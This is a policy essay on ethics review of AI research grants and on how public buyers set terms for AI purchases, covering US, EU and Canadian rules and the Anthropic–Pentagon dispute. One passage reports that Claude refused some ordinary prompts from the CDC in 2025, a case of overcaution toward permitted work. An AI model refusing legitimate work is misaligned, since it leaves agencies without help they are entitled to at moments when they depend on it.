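Stanford HAI describes the administrative problem as the time and expertise that reviewing takes. The founders expected this problem. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, David Magnus says that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is quite different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggested having staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first, which they thought would halve the number that faculty had to read. The letter to the NSF recommends adding one or two reviewers to the agency's existing panels, since that may take less time than setting up a separate process. But a panel that meets once to rank proposals cannot easily hold several rounds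 of discussion with each team.

### How larger funders do it

The European Union has handled thousands of research proposals by varying how closely it checks their ethics. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) describes the system in the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethics issues, such as personal data, animals, military use and misuse. Two or more outside experts usually screened the answers for proposals in line for funding, although European Research Council staff first set aside proposals that raised no immediate issues. Only serious or complex cases went on to a full assessment. The experts could clear a proposal, clear it on conditions or, very rarely, reject it.

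Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 4,936 received conditional clearance. In that group, the experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had declared, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out proposals whose applicants had dealt with everything properly, but it still fits Stanford's experience that applicants overlook a lot. Most of the issues, however, were of a different kind from those Stanford's panel focuses on, which concern what happens after the research. The most common involved human participants, personal data, work outside the EU, and health and safety, and these arise mainly while the research is going on.

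The two systems also differ in when researchers must comply. At Stanford, researchers don't receive the money until the review ends. In the EU's fellowship and doctoral training schemes, more than 99% of the experts' requirements were due after the parties had signed the grant agreement, compared with 26% for European Research Council grants. Late deadlines let research start sooner, but funders lose some of the leverage that makes funding a good moment for review.

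At the start of May 2026, UKRI began using structured questions on research policy, including ethics, in all new funding opportunities, and made them mandatory for research grants and fellowships. Its guidance for applicants, *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, updated on 24 September 2026, includes the question on misuse that UKRI had promised. Applicants must say how someone could misuse their research and what they are doing to prevent it, or indicate that the question isn't relevant.

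The question applies across disciplines, so a team building a language model has to consider it, as does a team studying a virus. But the guidance gives only one example, about curing a disease or countering a pathogen or toxin, and it refers only life scientists to a detailed policy. An AI team outside biology therefore gets a short prompt and little help, much as Stanford's first applicants did. For biological and biomedical projects, UKRI may seek further expert opinion or require a formal risk assessment before the work begins. This is closer to Stanford's rounds of feedback, but it happens only where reviewers or the funder see a need.

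### Do applicants name only the small risks?

Critics doubt that applicants for funding will describe the worst their work could do. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders tend to word their criteria around public benefit and the needs of society. This wording gives applicants little reason to volunteer a harm. The NSF, for example, has long judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts", meaning useful outcomes, and critics have complained that many broader impacts statements are of low quality.

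Better wording alone does not solve the problem. Prunkl and colleagues report an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscience researchers applying to a British research council had to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical concerns. The request was clear, but very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

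Stanford's first statements follow a similar pattern. Fourteen of the 35 seed applicants wrote about matters that belong to the institutional review board, such as participants' consent. Researchers seem to default to the risks they already know how to manage. A separate question about misuse, such as UKRI's, removes the incentive to write only about benefits, but it doesn't give researchers the expertise they lack.

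The timing of an ethics review also matters. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of broader impacts in every paper. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. By then the research was finished, so the advisers could change what the authors published but not how they had designed their projects.

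Defenders of the Stanford model answer that its panel brings in expertise while a project's design can still change. A philosopher or a sociologist may well raise a large risk that the applicant left out. Panellists found something new on 26 projects, which supports this. The teams who had to respond generally made more specific promises than they had at first, as the tutoring project did.

The stress sensor project shows that the correction can be modest. In their first statement, the researchers promised little more than to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features, and a chair met the team. The researchers then explained in writing how they would protect the data, but did not address what might happen once a company sold the technology. By the end of the review, they had promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the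 project. That might influence other engineers, but it does not bind an employer who buys the sensor.

The panel also let many of its concerns go unanswered. It raised new risks on 18 of the 25 seed projects that it passed without requiring a response. One was the satellite project, where panellists warned that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. HAI could require a short written reply to every new risk, and a line in the annual grant report on whether the team had kept its promises. Both would add to the work of the panellists, whose time is already the main constraint.

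## The case for public buyers scaling their demands to how the AI will be used

A public buyer has more control than a research funder over how people use a product, because it signs a contract with the supplier and directs its own staff. Supporters of conditions in public contracts want governments to ask a lot of a supplier whose AI helps decide who gets housing or benefits, and very little of one whose AI writes up meeting minutes.

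Purchasing power is part of the case. Governments are almost the only customers for some products, such as tools that inform bail decisions or check benefit claims, so a supplier that refuses their terms has few other buyers. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "the first line of defense" because most AI enters government through a purchase.

Governments also answer for the results in a way that most customers don't. A claimant can't switch to a rival benefits office the way she could delete an app she disliked. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that machine-learning tools contain policy choices that officials would normally have to make openly and defend with reasons. In a fraud tool, for example, someone has to decide how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate for each cheat caught. If the agency buys the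 tool like routine supplies, the supplier's engineers make that decision by default. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to involve technical experts and the public in these purchases, and to choose designs that let officials see and contest the choices built into the software.

Finally, a government can get evidence that most private customers can't. It can require test results as a condition of the sale, try the product on its own records and send in an auditor. It can also see what happens afterwards, such as how many claims flagged as fraud turn out to be honest. A large bank might negotiate for some of this, but a household or small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

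Public buyers need not make the same demands for every purchase. The same language model can summarise a meeting or help rank benefit claims, and an error in ranking claims does far more harm. Expertise is also scarce, so reviewing harmless tools leaves less time for dangerous ones. The Federation of American Scientists finds that many agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate what they buy, and it recommends that states review purchases in tiers according to risk, as San José and Colorado do.

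Grading by use can fail because officials may misjudge how the AI will be used, or staff may find new uses for it after the purchase. The United States, the European Union and Canada have each produced a graded system, and they handle this problem differently.

### The US federal memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two linked memos in April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how federal agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. Both exempt national security systems and most AI for research. They replaced memos from the Biden administration but kept much of the structure, including a chief AI officer in every agency, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out.

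An agency first works out whether M-25-22 applies. The memo doesn't cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. To decide whether a product is exempt, the agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The memo would probably cover word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI features.

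The next step is to decide whether the use is high-impact. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, as well as critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A use that meets the definition is high-impact even if a human reviews the output.

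OMB lists 15 groups of AI uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, predictions of reoffending, decisions on federal benefits, and the detection of fraud against government services. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the AI's output isn't a principal basis for a decision. The agency must publish a summary of that finding, and the chief AI officer can overrule it at any time.

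For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, effects on rights, costs and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
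3. Monitor performance and look for harm after deployment.
4. Train the staff who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. They must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless they have a waiver or the use is a pilot. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the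 chief AI officer. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The same officer has to promote AI adoption and decide when to waive the safeguards, so it is important that summaries of the waivers are published. Outsiders can then see whether an agency keeps waiving the same practice.

M-25-22 turns these duties into terms for suppliers. It applies to contracts tendered on or after 30 September 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts. Where practicable, agencies must state in the tender whether they expect a high-impact use and tell bidders what documentation they will need. The contract must then require the supplier to help with the minimum practices.

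Other terms apply to AI purchases more generally, whatever the impact. Suppliers may not use the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its explicit consent. They must protect personal information and make it feasible for the agency to switch to a competitor. They must also give the agency the access and time it needs to test the system regularly. OMB merely encourages agencies to require performance standards for new versions, with a return to the old version if the new one falls short. (A later memo, M-26-04, and the General Services Administration's draft clause add further terms.)

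Memo M-25-21 lets an agency that can't see a model's code or data give its test data to the supplier and get the results back, whereas M-25-22 advises agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations from the supplier. The second approach is safer, because a supplier that has seen the test data can tune its product to pass.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides clauses that public buyers can copy into their contracts, with a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary. Buyers don't have to use any of these. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document that doesn't represent its official position.

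The table compares the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) with the Commission's light version, whose Swedish translation is *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025).

| What the supplier must do | High-risk version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the contract and test before delivery | Required | Required |
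| Check training data for quality, gaps and bias | Required | Required |
| Hand over technical documentation and instructions | Required | Required |
| Build in automatic logs and keep them | Required | Required |
| Make the output interpretable | Required | Required |
| Let staff oversee, override and stop the system | Required | Required |
| Meet agreed standards of accuracy and security | Required | Required |
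| Correct breaches and tell the buyer | Required | Required |
| Provide proof of compliance on request | Required | Required |
| Use the buyer's data only for the contract, unless agreed otherwise | Required | Required |
| Run a documented quality management system | Required, with 12 elements | Absent |
| Complete a conformity assessment before delivery | Required, and again after a substantial modification | Absent |
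| Cooperate with audits | Required | Absent |
| Help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights | Optional | Required |
| Help explain individual decisions | Optional | Required |
| Help list the system in a public register | Optional | Absent |

The light version's requirements on risk, data, documentation, logs, oversight and accuracy are nearly identical to the full version's, and its Swedish text has a leftover reference to "the high-risk AI system". A small supplier still has to describe its design choices, training data and test results in detail.

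The light version mainly leaves out checks on the supplier. Under the full version, a buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. It can interview staff, visit the premises and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and also gives the supplier a reasonable fee, unless the audit finds a breach. Under the light version, the supplier makes most of the same promises, but the buyer relies largely on documents that the supplier provides. A better light version might require only a few promises that a buyer can easily verify.

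The conformity assessment adds less assurance than the audit, because suppliers carry it out themselves. They check that their quality system meets the contract's requirements, that the technical documents show compliance, and that the design process matches those documents.

Help with a fundamental rights assessment is optional for high-risk AI but required for other AI. This is probably because the AI Act will itself require public bodies to assess how most of the high-risk systems they use affect rights, while for other systems the contract has to create that duty.

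Some purchases need neither version. The commentary, as quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, recommends the light clauses for systems that aren't high-risk under the Act but could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and warns that even the light clauses are excessive in many cases. A system that poses no such danger can go without AI clauses, so in practice there are three grades.

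The choice between the versions depends on how the AI Act classifies the system, and suppliers can influence that classification. While the Act was still a draft, Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that suppliers might game their self-assessments to avoid the stricter rules, and that this would carry over into public contracts. He expected most purchases to use the light version. A buyer can protect itself by making its own assessment and choosing the full version if in doubt, since anyone can use the clauses.

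The full version matters more now that the EU has delayed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The first date covers fields including employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

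A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines. They published a quality management standard that month, but the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development. For about another year, a city that wants these protections from a supplier of stand-alone AI has to secure them by contract. The delay also weakens the city's bargaining position, because a supplier can reply that no law yet requires the work.

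### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before it uses such a system.

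The questionnaire has two kinds of question. Risk questions cover the system's design, the data it uses, the kind of decision, the people affected, and how serious and reversible the effects would be. The answers to these risk questions produce a raw impact score. Mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality checks, privacy protection and ways to challenge a decision.

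A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may cut its raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise the raw score stands. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

- **Level I (up to 25%).** The decision has little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible.
- **Level II (26% to 50%).** The impact is moderate, and the effects are likely to be short-term and reversible.
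- **Level III (51% to 75%).** The impact is high, and the effects are lasting and difficult to reverse.
- **Level IV (76% to 100%).** The impact is very high, and the effects are permanent.

The Treasury Board amended the directive in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2023 text sets these main requirements for each level:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
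| Review by outside experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human role | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Explanation to the person affected | General account of common results | Individual explanation after a refusal | Individual explanation after a refusal | Individual explanation after a refusal |
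| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test data for unintended bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases, and to let outside parties examine it. The supplier must grant these rights. The department is responsible for the other duties, but will need the supplier's help to answer questions about design and training data.

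The deduction rewards departments for adding safeguards, but a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 80% gets the full deduction. Near a boundary, that one percentage point can determine whether a human has to make the final decision.

### One city, two purchases

Suppose a city buys two AI products in December 2026. The first transcribes and summarises staff meetings. The second ranks housing-benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Each month investigators open cases on the top-ranked claims, and they can suspend payment while a case is open.

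None of the three systems binds the city. OMB's memos apply to US federal agencies, Canada's directive applies to its federal departments, and the EU's clauses are voluntary. But any city can use them as checklists.

#### The meeting tool

If the meeting tool is a feature of ordinary video-call software, it probably falls within OMB's exception for common commercial products, and the supplier would have no obligations under M-25-22. If it is a separate product whose main purpose is AI, the supplier would have to accept OMB's general terms on data, privacy, switching and testing. The use is not high-impact, so the seven minimum practices don't apply.

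The Canadian directive wouldn't apply either, because the tool makes no decisions about members of the public. Under the EU approach, the city could reasonably leave out the AI clauses. It might still include the one on data, since staff meetings can cover a colleague's illness or a planned dismissal. A tool that makes no harmful decisions can still leak confidential information, and buyers who assessed only its decisions would miss that risk.

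The answers change if the city starts using the tool to summarise benefit appeals and officers decide cases from the summaries. Someone could then lose their housing because a summary left something out. This use would probably be high-impact under OMB's test, and the Canadian directive would apply to a federal department that did the same. The contract should therefore name staff meetings as the intended purpose. The EU clauses have an annex for stating that purpose, and they treat a change after delivery that alters it as a substantial modification. The city also needs an internal rule, because the supplier may never learn that an officer has used the tool in a hearing.

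#### The fraud tool

OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes fraud detection. The tool's ranking largely determines whom the city investigates and whose payments it may suspend, so the supplier would have a weak argument if it said that the tool only sorts a queue and investigators make the decisions. Under OMB's approach, the supplier would have to let the city test the tool before and after deployment, and provide enough information about the data and the model for an impact assessment. The city would handle appeals itself.

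The classification is less certain under the EU's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier could argue that ranking claims for inspection does none of these. The Act also lets suppliers treat some listed systems as not high-risk if they do only preparatory work. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and this tool probably does. The city would be prudent to use the full clauses. It should also select the optional ones on rights assessments and individual explanations, because claimants will want to know why the city singled them out.

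Suppose the tool gets a raw impact score of 55% on Canada's questionnaire, largely because it uses personal data about people who may be poor and affects their income. That puts it at Level III, so a human would have to make the final decision. If the city earned 80% of the mitigation points, the 15% reduction would lower the score to about 47%, which is Level II, and the directive would allow the system to decide alone. The city should still have a human make the final decision, because the tool can lead to people losing their rent money.

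The three approaches would lead to these terms for the suppliers:

| Approach | Meeting-tool supplier | Fraud-tool supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US memos | Nothing if the AI is part of a common product; otherwise terms on data, privacy, switching and testing | The same general terms, plus testing and documentation for the minimum practices |
| EU clauses | Probably none, though the data clause is useful | The full version, including a quality system, conformity assessment and audits |
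| Canadian directive | None | Access for audits and investigations, plus information for the questionnaire and outside review |

#### Choosing the right number

The city also has to set the required levels of accuracy, because the EU clauses leave that annex blank. The obvious measure, the share of all claims the tool classifies correctly, can mislead. Suppose the city receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool flags 500 claims, and 120 of those are fraudulent. It has wrongly flagged 380 honest claims and missed 80 fraudulent ones, making 460 errors in all. The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.4%, even though 76% of the flagged claims were honest.

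A more useful contract would cap the share of flagged claims that turn out to be honest and would require separate figures for different groups of claimants. Setting the cap is the sort of policy choice that Mulligan and Bamberger wanted officials to make in public. The city council, for instance, could debate whether it is acceptable to investigate about three honest households for each fraud caught.

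To test the tool against that limit, the city could run it on old claims that the supplier has never seen and whose outcomes the city knows. But the city knows the outcomes only of claims that somebody investigated. If past investigators focused on certain neighbourhoods, a tool that did the same would score well. The city could get a fairer test by investigating a random sample of claims, though this would subject more honest people to investigation.

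### Shared forms for small public buyers

A town of 20,000 people may have one purchasing officer to do this work, without the lawyers and data scientists that a federal department may have. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José helped to start in 2023, offers such buyers free templates, including two designed for purchases. (The coalition is separate from the research organisation GovAI.)

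The AI FactSheet is a form that the supplier completes, somewhat like a nutrition label. It covers the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, known biases, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. The Vendor Agreement is a set of standard terms that an agency can attach to its contract, covering matters such as performance, the use of the agency's data, and changes to the system. Any agency can adapt both documents.

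The small town benefits because it doesn't have to know what to ask. Its officer can send the same FactSheet to both suppliers, skim the reply about the meeting tool, and ask a larger neighbour or a university for help with the other reply. Suppliers benefit too, because they can reuse one completed form for many customers. And a supplier that would ignore a single town's question has more reason to answer when hundreds of agencies ask the same one.

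The FactSheet contains only what the supplier chooses to write. A town that can't test the product has no easy way to check a claim about bias, and may have trouble telling a vague answer from a good one. Agencies could help by comparing the FactSheets they receive and sharing their own test results, if their contracts allow it. M-25-22 bars contract terms that stop federal agencies from disclosing test results internally, but a town would need a broader right to share them with other governments.

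Small buyers can also save work by sharing a whole contract. In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments can then adopt the contract without holding their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can concentrate risk, because weak terms spread to every government that adopts the contract. The lead state may also have bought the product for a different use. If it negotiated light terms for an assistant that drafts letters, a town that adopts the contract and uses the assistant to screen benefit claims will get the same light terms unless it adds its own.

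## The case for the government buyer setting its own terms of use

Suppliers set conditions too. Most AI developers have a usage policy, which lists things that customers may not do with the model, and a government that buys the model usually accepts the policy along with the supplier's other terms. A town that licenses a chatbot gives up nothing by promising not to write malware with it. The two sides clash when the policy forbids something lawful that officials want to do.

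Supporters of government control argue that elected officials should decide how the government uses the AI it buys. Voters can remove a mayor or a president, and courts and legislatures can check what an agency does, but the public has no vote on a software company's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, takes this view of military AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, by its senior fellow Thayer (2026), accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed its product in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

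Suppliers' usage policies could also make public policy depend on who won a contract. One supplier might forbid the use of its model in immigration raids, and another might forbid the use of its model in enforcing gun laws. An agency that bought from both would follow two private rules that no legislature had passed.

Officials also need to know in advance that a tool will do its job. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an agency might not have time for that during an outbreak.

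The opposing view is that a buyer who insists on being allowed every lawful use can remove safeguards that the developer judged necessary. A use can be lawful even if the model does it badly. An officer can't learn from the law on searches, for instance, how often a model confuses two people with the same name. The law may also be out of date, because legislators wrote much of it when watching a whole population took more staff than any agency had. The people at risk aren't party to the contract, and they may never learn of it if the work is secret. OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI don't protect them either, because M-25-21 exempts national security systems.

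Both sides accept that a supplier may refuse to sell, but they disagree about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. That question came before two federal courts in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

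That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly technical reasons for refusing. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Anthropic believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that giving up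 the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Better test results could answer an objection about reliability but not one about values.

The department's main reason was control. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is right, it is the department's best argument, because a commander can't reliably plan an operation that may depend on getting a supplier's permission by phone.

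Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

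Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

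Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

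### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that each authorizes a separate designation. The company therefore sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She held that this covers secret acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The evidence of danger was also weak. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, the government instead cited the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and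 the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change.

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. But she did not question the department's right to choose its AI vendor, and under her ruling the department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

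The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use an old version forever. Judge Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" such changes (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

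The two courts reached different results, but the D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts disagreed about the department's motive. Judge Lin saw retaliation for speech, whereas the D.C. majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation.

They also differed on whether the department could have taken a milder step. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other defence contractors' products. The D.C. majority therefore allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. The concern about other contractors is reasonable, but Judge Lin had pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors. She found no sign that the department had considered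 those rules.

Judge Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. case, thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is relevant to all conditions attached to public money, since American courts tolerate them largely because the recipient can refuse. That justification weakens if refusing costs a company much more than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures challenged in California could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

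On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government planned to appeal against Judge Lin's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands.

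### The GSA clause in three versions

On 6 March 2026, a week after the President's order, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001, that addressed use rights for a much wider range of federal purchases. Burr & Forman's legal alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the Anthropic dispute, although the timing doesn't prove that the dispute led to the clause.

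The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The product would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked questions about explosives, but could have kept a model trained to decline them. This distinction is odd, because a filter is easier to adjust for a bomb-disposal team than the model itself.

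An agency and a supplier could agree to revise the licence for a particular order, but they could not revise the rule that contractors use only American AI. That rule banned any component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled, so a contractor whose American chatbot relied on a Canadian speech-recognition model would have broken it.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls "substantial pushback from industry". This draft covered only large language models (LLMs) that process government data, protected trade secrets, and required written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ended a contract for cause. However, its duties still applied to the model's entire supply chain, including firms that had not signed the government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare,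 *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

GSA issued a third version of the clause after receiving more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which changes an agency's purchasing rules without a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and will remain in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

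| Subject | March draft | June draft | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other firms | The contractor answers for whoever provides the AI | Duties pass down according to a firm's role | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
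| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles retained | "Reasonable efforts" at factual and objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the supplier broke the principles | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

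### How the final terms work

Suppose an agency orders a $2 million AI assistant to draft letters to veterans. The prime contractor, the firm that signs the contract, builds it on another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers.

The clause applies because the language model is a material feature of the product and the letters contain government data. It has no effect, even if its text is in the contract, when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems. It also has no effect if the product has a language model that the agency doesn't require or use and that handles no government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes these rules. The final text expressly covers document and productivity tools, so a meeting summariser that M-25-22 might exempt as a common commercial product could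 still fall under the GSA clause.

The clause overrides any conflicting supplier terms, including terms of service that an employee accepts by clicking a button.

The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI (known as flowdown). But GSA now counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The server company would normally count. The developer would count if the letters passed through its systems, but probably not if it gave the prime contractor a copy of the model and never saw the letters. The prime contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. To show compliance, it uses their signed statements and records of its own checks.

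The prime contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, for instance if it discovers that the server company has kept veterans' letters for its own use. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safety guardrails, or makes it less truthful or effective.

The agency can run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend the assistant at any time. If the agency ends the order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor may have to pay up to $500,000, which is 25% of the order, for removing the assistant.

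#### Three kinds of open model

The clause defines three kinds of open AI:

- **A fully open model** has its design, trained parameters, code and data available for public inspection.
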